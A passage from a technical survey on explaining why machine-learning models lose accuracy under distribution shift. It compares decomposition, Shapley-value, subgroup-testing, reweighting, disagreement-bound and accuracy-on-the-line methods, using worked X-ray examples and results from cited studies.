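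The size of the label term, however, depends on the domain classifier. A classifier that can't tell the domains apart gives every example the same weight. The shared distribution is then the same as both domains, and the whole drop is attributed to the label term. The adversarial network was trained to make domain classifiers fail, and the classifier used here was only a logistic regression. A stronger classifier might have attributed some of the 5.3 points to changes in the inputs.

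### Dividing the drop among several changes

A real shift can involve many changes at once, such as older patients, different laboratory equipment and new admission rules. DISDE groups all changes in the inputs together. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides the drop among however many changes the analyst specifies.

Their method starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others. The graph splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable, called a mechanism, which gives the variable's distribution given its direct causes:

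$$p(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i p(v_i\mid \text{causes of } v_i).$$

For any set $A$ of mechanisms, one can imagine a hybrid domain in which those mechanisms follow the target and all others follow the source. Let $V(A)$ be the source network's risk in the hybrid domain minus its risk on the source. The effect of changing a mechanism $d$ can depend on what has already changed, so the method averages over all $n!$ orders in which the mechanisms could change:

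$$\text{share of } d=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[V(A_d\cup\{d\})-V(A_d)\big],$$

where $A_d$ contains the mechanisms that come before $d$ in the order. This is the Shapley value, which game theorists introduced in 1953 to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. The shares add up to the whole drop, and a mechanism that has not changed gets zero.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the risk in a hybrid domain by again reweighting source examples. For each changed mechanism, they multiply an example's weight by the ratio of the variable's target probability to its source probability, both given its causes. They get this ratio from two domain classifiers, one using only the variable's causes and the other using the causes and the variable itself. The ratio is the second classifier's odds that the example came from the target, divided by the first's.

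The X-ray example shows why the graph matters. If the analyst draws a graph in which the image causes the label, the mechanisms are $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$. Changing $p(x)$ first raises the error from 10% to 16.7%, and then changing $p(y \mid x)$ raises it to 50%. In the other order, the error rises from 10% to 35.6% and then to 50%. Averaging over the two orders attributes 10.6 points of the increase to $p(x)$ and 29.4 to $p(y \mid x)$.

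Now suppose the disease causes both the marker and the finding. The proportion of patients with pneumonia and the link from disease to finding have not changed. Only the link from disease to marker has changed, so it accounts for all 40 points. With this answer the hospital knows where to look, yet both calculations use the same network and the same data. Zhang and colleagues point out that observational data can't in general be used to determine the direction of causation, so the graph has to come from knowledge of the subject.

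In their main case study, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care using patients at four hospitals in the Midwestern United States, then applied it to patients at four in the South, with only 250 labelled target patients. They also removed some older patients from the source data to create a known age shift. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366. Their method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. When they added older patients to the source data and retrained the model, performance on the target improved by 10.8%, more than when they retrained it on the few target patients or on both datasets combined.

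That roughly confirms the share for age. The shares for vital signs and laboratory results are less certain because they depend on a graph drawn from earlier attempts to infer causes from the same database.

Other methods do not need a causal graph. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) divides both the input part and the label part of a drop among individual variables. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that sorts examples into subgroups. The players in its Shapley calculation are the proportions of examples with a yes answer at each question, and a separate term measures what the tree leaves unexplained.

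On breast cancer data, a model's average predicted rate of malignancy was 25.3 points lower for later cases than for those from January 1989. One tree explained all but 0.4% of that drop and attributed most of it to a larger share of cases with few abnormalities in one feature of the cell nuclei. The method needs no labels, but the change in predictions that it explains may be entirely correct, since fewer of the later patients may have had cancer.

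### Finding the patients who are affected

A network whose performance drops by 2 points overall may drop by 20 for a tenth of patients. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) look for such groups with a method called SHIFT, which tests hypotheses instead of dividing up the total drop.

The analyst first chooses the smallest group size worth considering and the largest acceptable drop in performance. SHIFT then tests whether performance has dropped by more than that amount in any group of at least that size, with separate tests for drops caused by changed inputs and by changed labels. Testing every possible group is impossible, so SHIFT uses half of the data to find a likely group and the other half to test it. For label changes, the likely group is the people whose estimated loss has risen by more than the limit.

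If SHIFT finds an affected group, it tests whether a shift in each small set of variables could alone account for the performance drop in every group. It reports the sets that the data do not rule out. With little data, the list may therefore include wrong explanations, and more data should shorten it.

In simulations with 8,000 examples from each domain, SHIFT detected a harmful label change confined to one subgroup 56% of the time. Two standard tests for any change in the data detected it 26% and 6% of the time. SHIFT still missed the change 44% of the time, so a negative result from it is weak evidence that no subgroup has been harmed.

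Singh and colleagues then trained a network on census data from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance. Its accuracy was 13.7 points lower in Louisiana, and 19.4 points lower in a subgroup that made up about half the Louisiana data. According to SHIFT, demographic variables were enough to explain the drop. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup, using those variables, raised the overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 for retraining on everything. The confidence intervals for the two updates overlap, so the advantage is uncertain. However, retraining on everything made predictions much worse in a smaller subgroup, which the targeted update largely avoided.

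The second case was a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 points when it moved from an academic hospital to one serving mostly poorer patients, and by 15.4 points in a subgroup of about 42% of the new patients. The number of earlier emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both input and label changes. Singh and colleagues found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently, and corrected the extraction. SHIFT then no longer detected a significant loss from changed inputs.

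### How far the split depends on choices

One objection to these methods is that they report the analyst's choices, such as the order of changes, as facts about the shift. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a fixed order for credit-risk models: test for a changed mix of borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attribute the rest to degradation of the model. SHIFT also changes inputs before labels. In the X-ray example, this order assigns 33.3 points to labels and the reverse order assigns 25.6. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures the label change on target inputs and the second on source inputs. The label change does more harm on target inputs because the cues disagree more often there.

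Shapley values avoid favouring one order by averaging over all of them. DISDE avoids choosing an order by using a shared distribution, but that distribution must also be chosen. Cai and colleagues consider two alternatives. One is proportional to the smaller of the two densities. The other adds the densities but keeps only inputs where the ratio of the smaller to the larger is above a threshold.

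| Shared distribution | Hard inputs | Labels | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.9 | 28.9 | 8.1 |
| Smaller density | 2.3 | 28.2 | 9.5 |
| Sum of densities, threshold 0.5 | 3.4 | 29.4 | 7.2 |
| Sum of densities, threshold 0.6 | −7.3 | 17.3 | 30.0 |

At a threshold of 0.6, images with conflicting cues no longer count as shared, and most of the drop is attributed to new inputs instead. Cai and colleagues advise against using a threshold for this reason. Their other two definitions of the shared distribution gave similar results on the census data. One can therefore repeat the analysis with several orders and shared distributions, and trust only the conclusions that hold in every case. In the X-ray example, labels account for most of the drop in either order and under both definitions that don't use a threshold.

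The choice of which variables to record matters more than the choice of formula, as the missing education column showed, and trying other formulas does not make up for a missing variable. A large label term is a good reason to look for a missing variable, but it does not show which one is missing.

Searching for a few responsible variables also assumes that only a few are responsible. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026) compared daily sales of 50 items across ten stores and found that the differences between stores were spread over many combinations of variables. These differences roughly followed a bell curve, but a wider one than chance would produce. This fits a model in which many small random changes affect both $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$. For a shift of this kind, a short list of causes will be misleading even if it is computed carefully.

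### Too little overlap

All of these calculations need inputs that occur in both domains. Without them, DISDE has no shared distribution and its split is invalid. Zhang and colleagues' method needs more overlap because it reweights source examples to imitate the target. For every mechanism, any value that occurs in the target must also occur in the source. The method could not imitate the general population using source data only from people under 26.

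DISDE handles that case by placing older people in the new-input term. But the source contains no older people, so nobody can know whether $p(y \mid x)$ would have been the same for them. The 17.2 points that DISDE assigned to new inputs could include a change in labels that affects only older people. Cai and colleagues knew that their new-input term included no such change because they had taken both samples from the same population.

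For images, the two distributions may not overlap in practice. A domain classifier as good as Zech and colleagues' network would give nearly every X-ray a weight close to zero, so the estimates would depend on a few unusual images. Replacing the image with a few recorded features restores overlap, but the split then depends on which features are recorded.

An analyst can at least measure whether enough overlap remains to detect a label change. In *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, Oda (2026) trains one domain classifier on inputs alone and another on inputs with their labels. If the distribution of labels given the input has changed, the second classifier should have a lower cross-entropy. The difference between the two cross-entropies estimates how much information the label adds about the domain beyond what the input provides.

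With equal numbers of examples from each domain, inputs and labels together can supply at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, of this information. In the X-ray example, the inputs supply 0.03 and the labels add 0.07. If the inputs alone supplied 0.65, the labels could add at most 0.04, even if every label had changed. Oda therefore treats a low value for the labels as inconclusive when the inputs make the domains easy to tell apart.

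The same work shows that training one predictor per domain and testing each on the other's data can give misleading results. In a two-dimensional test, a score of this kind rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the inputs moved apart, even though the rule for labels stayed the same, because each predictor made errors on inputs it had never seen. Oda's measure stayed within 0.002 of zero. However, it measures changes in the data, and a large change may have no effect on a particular network's errors.

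### Estimating the drop without target labels

The methods described so far for attributing error need labelled target examples, which may arrive months late. If only the inputs have changed, reweighting the source examples can give an estimate of the target error without target labels. The weights often come from a domain classifier, but they can be unstable, with a few examples dominating the estimate.

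Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, replace the classifier with a less ambitious requirement. The weighted source data only have to match the target on chosen summary statistics $\Phi(x)$, and among all weights that achieve this, the method selects the ones closest to uniform. The solution always has the form

$$\text{weight of example } i \;\propto\; \exp\big(\xi\cdot\Phi(x_i)\big),$$

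with one adjustable number in $\xi$ for each statistic. By default, the statistics are the shares of examples in each of ten ranges of every feature and of the network's own output. Amoukou and colleagues prove that matching is sufficient when the statistics can express every possible disagreement between two rules in $\mathcal{H}$, and some rule does well on both domains. The ten ranges only approximate the first condition.

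Entropic projection was tested on 292 shifts made by splitting three tabular datasets on one feature at a time. For the shifts that raised the error most, its estimates of the error were off by 0.009 on average, compared with 0.026 using weights from a domain classifier. On census data from different states and years, entropic projection detected 98% of harmful shifts and the domain classifier detected 84%. Its advantage was less clear for retraining, where the two sets of weights gave almost identical improvements on the most harmful of the 292 shifts.

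The X-ray example violates the second condition because no rule has low error at both hospitals. Each marker and each finding is equally common in both domains, so the default statistics already match. The method would therefore leave every weight unchanged and predict a target error of 10%, but the true error is 50%. Amoukou and colleagues say that no reweighting method can be expected to work when the domains conflict like this.

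Full matching can also overcorrect. Zhang and Rothenhäusler studied entropy-balancing weights, which rest on the same principle, for cases where only target subgroup averages are available. Under their model of many small random changes, training with these weights is equivalent in large samples to moving the source predictor a full step towards the target. A well-chosen smaller step does at least as well, because part of the observed difference is noise.

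### A changed population or a broken pipeline

The change in emergency visits in the hospital study came from how the hospital's software recorded patients, not from the cause a statistical description would suggest. The patients themselves need not have changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shift in the recorded data isn't enough to tell whether the patients or the recording changed, and that a wrong guess makes estimates worse.

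Their example is a music streaming service that predicts which users will cancel. Suppose the recorded activity of many users drops to zero. They may have stopped listening, in which case more of them will cancel. Or the software may have failed to match users with their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case they are as likely to cancel as before.

Leest and colleagues simulated both situations and a mixture of the two, and tested two ways of estimating performance without new labels. Reweighting assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport pairs each new record with a similar old one and copies its label, which assumes that the service now records the same customers differently. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cancellations found with the share of warnings that were correct.

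| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works only when its assumption about the cause is right. Otherwise it does worse than assuming that nothing has happened.

Their remedy, counterfactual model testing, uses the software's logs. If the logs show that 40% of records failed to match, the analyst breaks the same share of old, labelled records in the same way, then reweights them to resemble the new population, using only variables that the fault did not affect. Running the network on these reweighted records estimates its current performance, and repeating the test without one fault estimates how much repairing that fault would improve it.

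On twelve public datasets with simulated missing values, the resulting accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for reweighting alone and 3.4 for assuming no change. In a simulated twelve-week run of the streaming example, a large matching failure had little effect in week 6, while a fault in the payment data had the most. Ranking repairs by the number of broken records would have put them in the wrong order. In week 8, however, the method missed a sharp fall in performance that coincided with a near doubling of cancellations. It can't detect changes that the unaffected variables don't reflect.

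Leest and colleagues also assumed in their experiments that the logs identified the faults correctly. When they hid some of the faults, the estimates got worse but were still better than assuming no change. The method is a good answer to the pipeline objection for companies that keep such logs. A hospital that receives only the final table of patient data has to ask how each suspicious column was made, as Singh and colleagues did.

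### Where in the network the fault lies

Attributions based on recorded inputs depend on the network only through its outputs, so two networks with the same outputs always get the same attribution. Suppose one X-ray network has discarded the lung finding in an early layer, while another has kept it but gives it too little weight in the last layer. Both networks rely on the marker, and DISDE assigns 2.9, 28.9 and 8.1 points in both cases. Retraining the last layer would repair only the second network. Anjidani and colleagues' bound on the difference in risk between two networks has the same limitation because it also relies on outputs.

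Applying DISDE to a representation, as Cai and colleagues did with the satellite images, does distinguish the two networks. If the first network's last hidden layer contains only the marker, its representations are distributed identically at both hospitals, and DISDE attributes all 40 points to the label term. The second network's layer contains both cues and keeps the original split. This comparison shows that the first network's representation lacks the finding, but not which earlier layer discarded it or whether changing that layer would restore it.

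## Comparing the predictions of the two networks

Comparing the predictions of the source and target networks can reveal, without labels, the images on which they differ. It can't reveal whether a network has discarded the lung finding or gives it too little weight, because both kinds of network can make the same predictions.

### Disagreement and error

With two classes, networks that give the same answer are both right or both wrong. Their error rates can therefore differ only because of inputs on which they disagree, and on each of those exactly one network is right. Let $D_T(f_S,f_T)$ be the share of target inputs on which they disagree, and let $a$ be the share of these disagreements on which the target network is right. Then

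$$R_T(f_S)-R_T(f_T)=D_T(f_S,f_T)\,(2a-1).$$

In the X-ray example, $f_S$ follows the marker and $f_T$ follows the finding. The two networks disagree on half the target images, and $f_T$ is right on 80% of those, which gives the excess target error of 0.30 found earlier.

Unlabelled images are enough to measure $D_T$ but not $a$. Since $D_T$ is 50% here, the error rates can't differ by more than 50 points. They must also add up to at least 50%, because one of the two networks is wrong on each image where they disagree. They actually add up to 70%, since both networks are wrong on another 10% of images. The disagreement rate doesn't show which network is better. In the other target described at the start, where the marker still works and the finding has become useless, the same two networks also disagree on half the images, but the one that follows the marker is better by 40 points.

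Finding $a$ requires labels only for images on which the networks disagree. With more than two classes, these labels still give the difference in error, but those for images where the networks give different wrong answers don't affect it.

Two networks can disagree for reasons unrelated to their training domains, as D'Amour and colleagues showed with copies of ResNet-50 trained with different random seeds. A second network trained on the source data with a new seed is therefore a useful control. If it disagrees with $f_S$ as often as $f_T$ does, the disagreement rate is not evidence that training on the target data changed what $f_T$ learned.

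### Overlapping errors

Two accurate networks agree often even if they have nothing in common. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two observers who are each right 95% of the time and whose errors are independent: they are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of items. Error consistency corrects for this. If the accuracies are $A_1$ and $A_2$, chance alone makes the observers both right or both wrong at a rate of

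$$c_{\text{exp}}=A_1A_2+(1-A_1)(1-A_2),$$

and with $c_{\text{obs}}$ as the observed rate, the measure is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

$\kappa$ is 1 if the two networks always fail on the same inputs and 0 if their errors are independent. In the X-ray example, $\kappa$ is 0 on both domains because the networks use cues that are independent given the class. Two networks that both follow the marker have a $\kappa$ of 1.

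A low $\kappa$ can also result from unequal accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that $\kappa$ can't be high for two classifiers with very different accuracies. With accuracies of 50% and 80%, as on the target X-rays, the networks must differ in correctness on at least 30% of images, so $\kappa$ can't exceed 0.4. Source and target networks usually differ in accuracy on the target, so one should compare $\kappa$ with this maximum rather than with 1.

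A high $\kappa$ doesn't prove that two networks share a shortcut, because some items are hard for any network. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 language models answered three sets of questions about what sentences imply. On one set, all 32 contradicted the human answer on 38 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such questions would have been far below one. According to the same study, differences in difficulty between questions could produce this clustering even if the models had no common source of error.

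### TRACE: a bound built from two networks

The disagreement between two networks limits how far their risks can differ. Anjidani and colleagues use TRACE to try to explain why the risks differ. They again study the source domain, where $f_T$ replaces $f_S$, and they assume covariate shift.

Write $\hat R_S$ and $\hat R_T$ for average losses on the training samples. The bound links the two source risks through a chain of intermediate ones:

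$$R_S(f_S)\to\hat R_S(f_S)\to\hat R_T(f_T)\to R_T(f_T)\to R_S(f_T).$$

The total change can't be larger than the sum of the steps, so

$$\begin{aligned}|R_S(f_T)-R_S(f_S)|\;\le\;&\underbrace{|R_S(f_S)-\hat R_S(f_S)|}_{\text{source gap}}+\underbrace{|\hat R_S(f_S)-\hat R_T(f_T)|}_{\text{discrepancy}}\\&+\underbrace{|\hat R_T(f_T)-R_T(f_T)|}_{\text{target gap}}+\underbrace{|R_T(f_T)-R_S(f_T)|}_{\text{shift penalty}}.\end{aligned}$$

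The discrepancy compares different networks on different data. Anjidani and colleagues therefore insert $\hat R_T(f_S)$ in the middle and split it in two:

$$|\hat R_S(f_S)-\hat R_T(f_T)|\le\underbrace{|\hat R_S(f_S)-\hat R_T(f_S)|}_{\text{data shift}}+\underbrace{|\hat R_T(f_S)-\hat R_T(f_T)|}_{\text{model change}}.$$

Each term then gets an estimate from data.

| Term | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Source gap, target gap | Difference between each network's loss on its training data and on held-out data |
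| Model change | Average distance between the two networks' outputs on target inputs, times a constant |
| Data shift | Sensitivity of $f_S$ times the distance between source and target inputs |
| Shift penalty | Sensitivity of $f_T$ times the same distance |

TRACE measures how far apart the source and target inputs are with a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the source inputs would have to move for their distribution to match the target's. It compares representations from a frozen ResNet-50, because distances between raw pixels mean little. A network's sensitivity is how quickly its loss can change as the input changes, and TRACE estimates it as the 99th percentile of the size of the loss's gradient over a set of examples. Additional terms account for finite samples.

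The resulting number is not a guaranteed bound, because the guarantee requires the 99th percentile to be an upper limit on sensitivity, and 1% of the measured gradients exceed it by definition. The proof also doesn't account for labels varying with the input. For example, a network that gives every patient a 10% chance of pneumonia has the same loss for a given label on every image, so its sensitivity and estimated shift penalty are both zero. But if pneumonia is clearly visible in 10% of source images and 30% of target images, the network's average cross-entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.76. This change is a covariate shift, as TRACE assumes, but the proof also needs the unstated assumption that label probabilities change smoothly with the input.

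### From the source domain to the target domain

Most people who ask why a model fails on new data want to know about the target. Swapping the two domains and the two networks in the bound gives a limit on the excess target error:

$$|R_T(f_S)-R_T(f_T)|\le \text{both gaps}+|\hat R_T(f_T)-\hat R_S(f_S)|+|R_S(f_S)-R_T(f_S)|.$$

The last term is now the size of the performance drop. The gaps vanish with unlimited data. In the X-ray example, the bound is then $0.10+0.40=0.50$, compared with an actual excess of 0.30.

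Estimating the last term from inputs alone can make the bound false if the shift is not a covariate shift. At the hospital that broadened its definition of "complications", the patients are the same as before, so the distance between the inputs is zero. Each network is perfect on its own domain, so the other terms are also zero. The bound would be 0, but the excess target error is 15 points. Splitting the discrepancy avoids this failure because the model-change term counts the 15% of patients on whom the networks disagree.

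On any domain, the difference between two networks' error rates is at most the share of that domain's inputs on which they disagree. This bound requires no assumption about the shift. In the X-ray example, it limits the change in error on the source to 26 percentage points and the excess error on the target to 50. For cross-entropy, the average distance between the networks' outputs takes the place of the disagreement rate. TRACE measures this distance on target inputs, then adds shift terms to bound the change on the source. An analyst who still has source inputs could compare the outputs on those inputs and omit the shift terms, and one who has labelled source data could measure $R_S(f_T)$ directly.

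### Terms of a bound and shares of a cause

Anjidani and colleagues use the terms for attribution, taking a large shift term to mean that the inputs have moved and a large model-change term to mean that retraining was unstable. But an upper bound adds up the sizes of steps that may cancel out. In the X-ray example, the source risk changes by 10 points when $f_T$ replaces $f_S$. The refined chain goes from 0.10 ($f_S$ on the source) to 0.50 ($f_S$ on the target) and then to 0.20 ($f_T$ on the target). TRACE would count 40 points of data shift and 30 of model change, for a total of 70 points when the actual change is 10. The parts calculated with DISDE or Shapley values at least add up to the actual drop.

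If nobody replaces the network, the model change and the change in risk are both zero, but the data-shift term and the shift penalty are still 40 points each.

The cause of the risk change is known in the experiments with synthetic data, so they can test whether the terms of the bound identify it. In one, the researchers moved two clusters of points and trained a network before and after the move. A larger move raised the risk change from 0.047 to 0.710 and the bound from 2.09 to 32.72. Model change accounted for 32.68 of the larger bound, and data shift for less than 0.01. The network changed because the researchers had changed the data, so a reader who took the terms as causes would wrongly attribute the risk change to the retraining.

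Anjidani and colleagues also use a linear regression to argue that the bound grows at the right rate, because both the true risk change and the shift penalty are proportional to the size of the shift. Their formula for the difference in weights, however, makes the risk change proportional to the square of a small shift. With one input, a true weight of 1 and a regularisation strength of 1, moving the input's mean by 0.1 changes the source risk by 0.0025, and moving it by 0.01 changes it by 0.000025. The risk change falls a hundredfold while the shift penalty falls only tenfold, so the bound becomes looser as the shift gets smaller. In this example the new network is also better on the source, which a bound on the absolute change can't show.

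The evidence from images is mixed. In one experiment, a network trained on photographs then learned from labelled paintings, which were added 50 per round and chosen by one of two rules.

| Labelled paintings | Wasserstein rule: output distance | Wasserstein rule: change in source error (points) | Other rule: output distance | Other rule: change in source error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42.2 | 5.8 | 27.8 | 3.4 |
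| 100 | 48.9 | 8.7 | 39.1 | 3.7 |
| 150 | 47.0 | 6.8 | 55.0 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 45.4 | 5.7 | 53.5 | 4.4 |
| 250 | 44.7 | 5.1 | 66.6 | 4.5 |

Over all ten results, the rank correlation between output distance and the change in source error is only about 0.04. The second rule also changed the source error less than the first rule did in every round. These results don't support Anjidani and colleagues' view that the growing output distance under the second rule was instability that caused poor source performance.

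TRACE did much better as a gate that approves or rejects updates. For 20 networks fine-tuned on sketches, its score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the damage on photographs, and at one threshold it separated harmful from harmless updates perfectly. The distance between the domains was almost the same for all 20 candidates, so differences in the score came almost entirely from the output distance. A simple baseline, the network's confidence in its top answer, did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.98 at that threshold. The experiment is decent evidence that, among updates from one starting network to one new domain, those that change the outputs most do the most harm, but it doesn't test the attribution.

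### Accuracy on a line

A single pair of networks leaves open whether a drop is peculiar to that source network. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 networks and older kinds of classifier. They plotted each one's accuracy on the source against its accuracy on a target. For many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_T)=a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_S)+b.$$

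Here $A_S$ and $A_T$ are the source and target accuracies, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy to a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested on a newly collected version, the line explained 99.7% of the variance. Changing the architecture, the length of training or the amount of source data only moved a classifier along the line.

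A simple model shows how this can happen. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, and a linear classifier's accuracy depends on the distance between the clouds along the direction it uses, relative to their spread. Suppose the shift multiplies the distance by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and also moves the clouds in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, so the random move hardly matters and the result is a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. If the spread doubles and the distance stays the same, an accuracy of 97.7% falls to 84%, and one of 84% falls to 69%.

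The model is valid only if the shift is unrelated to what the classifier learned. The hospital marker example violates this condition because the shift destroys the feature that source training favours.

When a line holds, its distance below the diagonal is the performance drop, which is the same for all source-trained networks of a given accuracy. The cause is then something these networks share, such as the source data or a harder target. Miller and colleagues separated these two causes by testing networks trained on ImageNet, which can classify CIFAR-10 images without training on them. These networks fell on a different line, closer to the diagonal but still below it, so part of the drop seems to come from training on CIFAR-10 and part from the new images being harder for current methods. The reference in this comparison is a network trained on neither domain, instead of $f_T$.

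### Agreement on a line

Fitting the accuracy line requires target labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed how to estimate it without them. For pairs of source-trained networks, they plotted how often the two agree on source inputs against how often they agree on target inputs. When the networks' accuracies lay on a line, the agreement rates did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so one can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy. A refined version of the method also uses each network's own agreement rates with the others.

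| Target | Variance explained by accuracy line | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement | Average error of estimated accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images for ImageNet | 99.7% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 2.1 |
| New images for CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 0.77 | 0.84 | 3.9 |
| Later satellite images | 99.8% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| Wildlife cameras at new sites | 73.8% | 0.70 | 0.41 | 5.0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 26.3% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 5.5 |

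For a CIFAR-10 network with 95% source accuracy, the accuracy line gives 84% on the new images and the agreement line gives 88%, so small differences in slope matter. Saved copies from different stages of a single training run can replace the collection of networks, with some loss of precision. The slopes matched only for neural networks, and Baek and colleagues did not explain the match.

Agreement between two source networks can be misleading when both rely on the same shortcut. Suppose several X-ray networks all rely on the marker, but each misreads it on a different random few percent of images. Any two networks then agree as often on the target domain as on the source domain, so the agreement line is the diagonal. This line predicts a target accuracy of almost 90%, but the true accuracy is 50%.

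*ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods of predicting target accuracy without labels fail when the subgroups in the data come from a strong spurious correlation. Without such a correlation, agreement ranked networks well, with rank correlations from 0.68 to 0.92 across seven categories of pictures. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compared ways of choosing a model for blood-cell images taken under new conditions. Rankings based on agreement had a correlation of 0.88 with true performance, compared with 0.27 for source accuracy. But the classes were equally common in that test, which may not be true in a hospital.

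### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues already knew of exceptions to the linear relationship between source and target accuracy. On tissue slides from a new hospital, networks with 95% source accuracy scored from 50% to 95%. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the linear fit, which then explained 44% of the variance. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, the fit explained 93%, as the bell-curve model predicts.

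The correlation between source and target accuracy can even be negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a shortcut for the label. When they corrupted many labels and trained until the networks had memorised them, networks with higher source accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy. The correlation was positive when the labels weren't corrupted or when training stopped before memorisation was complete. They argue that a network can fit a wrong label only by using irrelevant features, and that a shift in those features then causes errors. In a simple linear version with noisy labels, adding source data raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy.

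Networks with higher source accuracy can also have higher accuracy on the target set as a whole, yet lower accuracy on part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 networks to detect abnormal chest X-rays and tested them on images from another hospital system. Across the networks, source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. They then searched for a large subset of target images with the lowest possible correlation, and found one with 77% of the images and a correlation of −0.60.

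Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with some networks and calculated the correlation with others, to guard against the objection that a search for a negative correlation will find one. The correlation was still negative, though weaker, when the two groups of networks had different architectures. It stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero for the most frequently misclassified images, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The selected subset contained more patients with certain conditions of the lung lining, which makes a shortcut plausible but doesn't identify it.

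*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* concludes more broadly that most popular benchmarks show the line because their shifts don't make spurious features harmful. On this view, the line depends as much on the choice of target as on the networks. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied a shift much closer to the X-ray example, in which the link between an example's origin and its label changes. Over five training runs, the strength of that link in the target data predicted worst-group accuracy on the target well, while worst-group accuracy on the source did not. An analyst who suspects a particular shortcut can therefore learn more by varying its strength in the test data than by comparing source scores.

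### Eliminating explanations: infrared images of tissue

Comparing two networks is more informative when each further experiment rules out one explanation. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with networks that detect prostate tumours. The researchers imaged tissue in ten infrared bands, then stained the same tissue with the usual dyes and photographed it in colour. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights on the stained images reached 83.9% accuracy on new patients, and one trained on the infrared images reached 76.4%.

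Each network was tested on its own kind of image, so the study compares two training domains and does not test transfer from one to the other. The 7.5 points correspond to $R_T(f_T)-R_S(f_S)$, with stained images as the source and infrared images as the target. The study did not measure the performance drop or the excess target error.

To check whether the infrared images contain less information about tumours, Oh and colleagues trained a network to translate them into stained images, then trained a classifier on the translated images. Its accuracy was 83.2%. Translation can't add information about the tissue in a particular image, so the infrared images must have contained enough information to reach that accuracy. The confidence intervals for accuracy are wide, at 4 to 5 points either way, but the same pattern is clearer in AUC, which was 0.908 for stained images, 0.830 for infrared and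 0.894 for translated ones.

Reducing the infrared images from ten channels to three did not help by itself, so the extra channels probably weren't what made learning harder. Three compression methods gave accuracies between 68.5% and 74.3%. This test is weaker than the translation because compression may also have removed useful information. Lack of capacity is also an unlikely cause, since the same architecture succeeded on the translated images.

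Oh and colleagues then averaged each image down to a single colour or spectrum, removing all spatial detail, and retrained the networks. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points on stained images but by less than half a point on infrared images, so shapes and textures had barely helped the original infrared network classify images from new patients. In direct tests, too, distorting the texture of infrared images barely changed that network's predictions, while altering the spectral channels changed them a great deal. Oh and colleagues attribute this reliance on the spectrum to simplicity bias, because the spectrum alone is easy to learn and is enough to classify most training images correctly. General methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts raised accuracy to 80.4% at best.

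The infrared networks with and without spatial detail gave the same answer on 84% of test images. A version of $\kappa$ that corrects for how often each network predicts each class was 0.62, compared with 0.26 for the stained images. Oh and colleagues call this strong behavioural equivalence, but the networks still disagreed on 16% of images. Since their accuracies are almost equal, each must be the only correct one on about 8% of test images. The network with spatial detail also scored about 5 points higher on its training images, so it had learned something from the detail that did not carry over to new patients. We can't tell from its predictions alone whether its layers also contained spatial features that would have carried over.

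## Comparing internal representations

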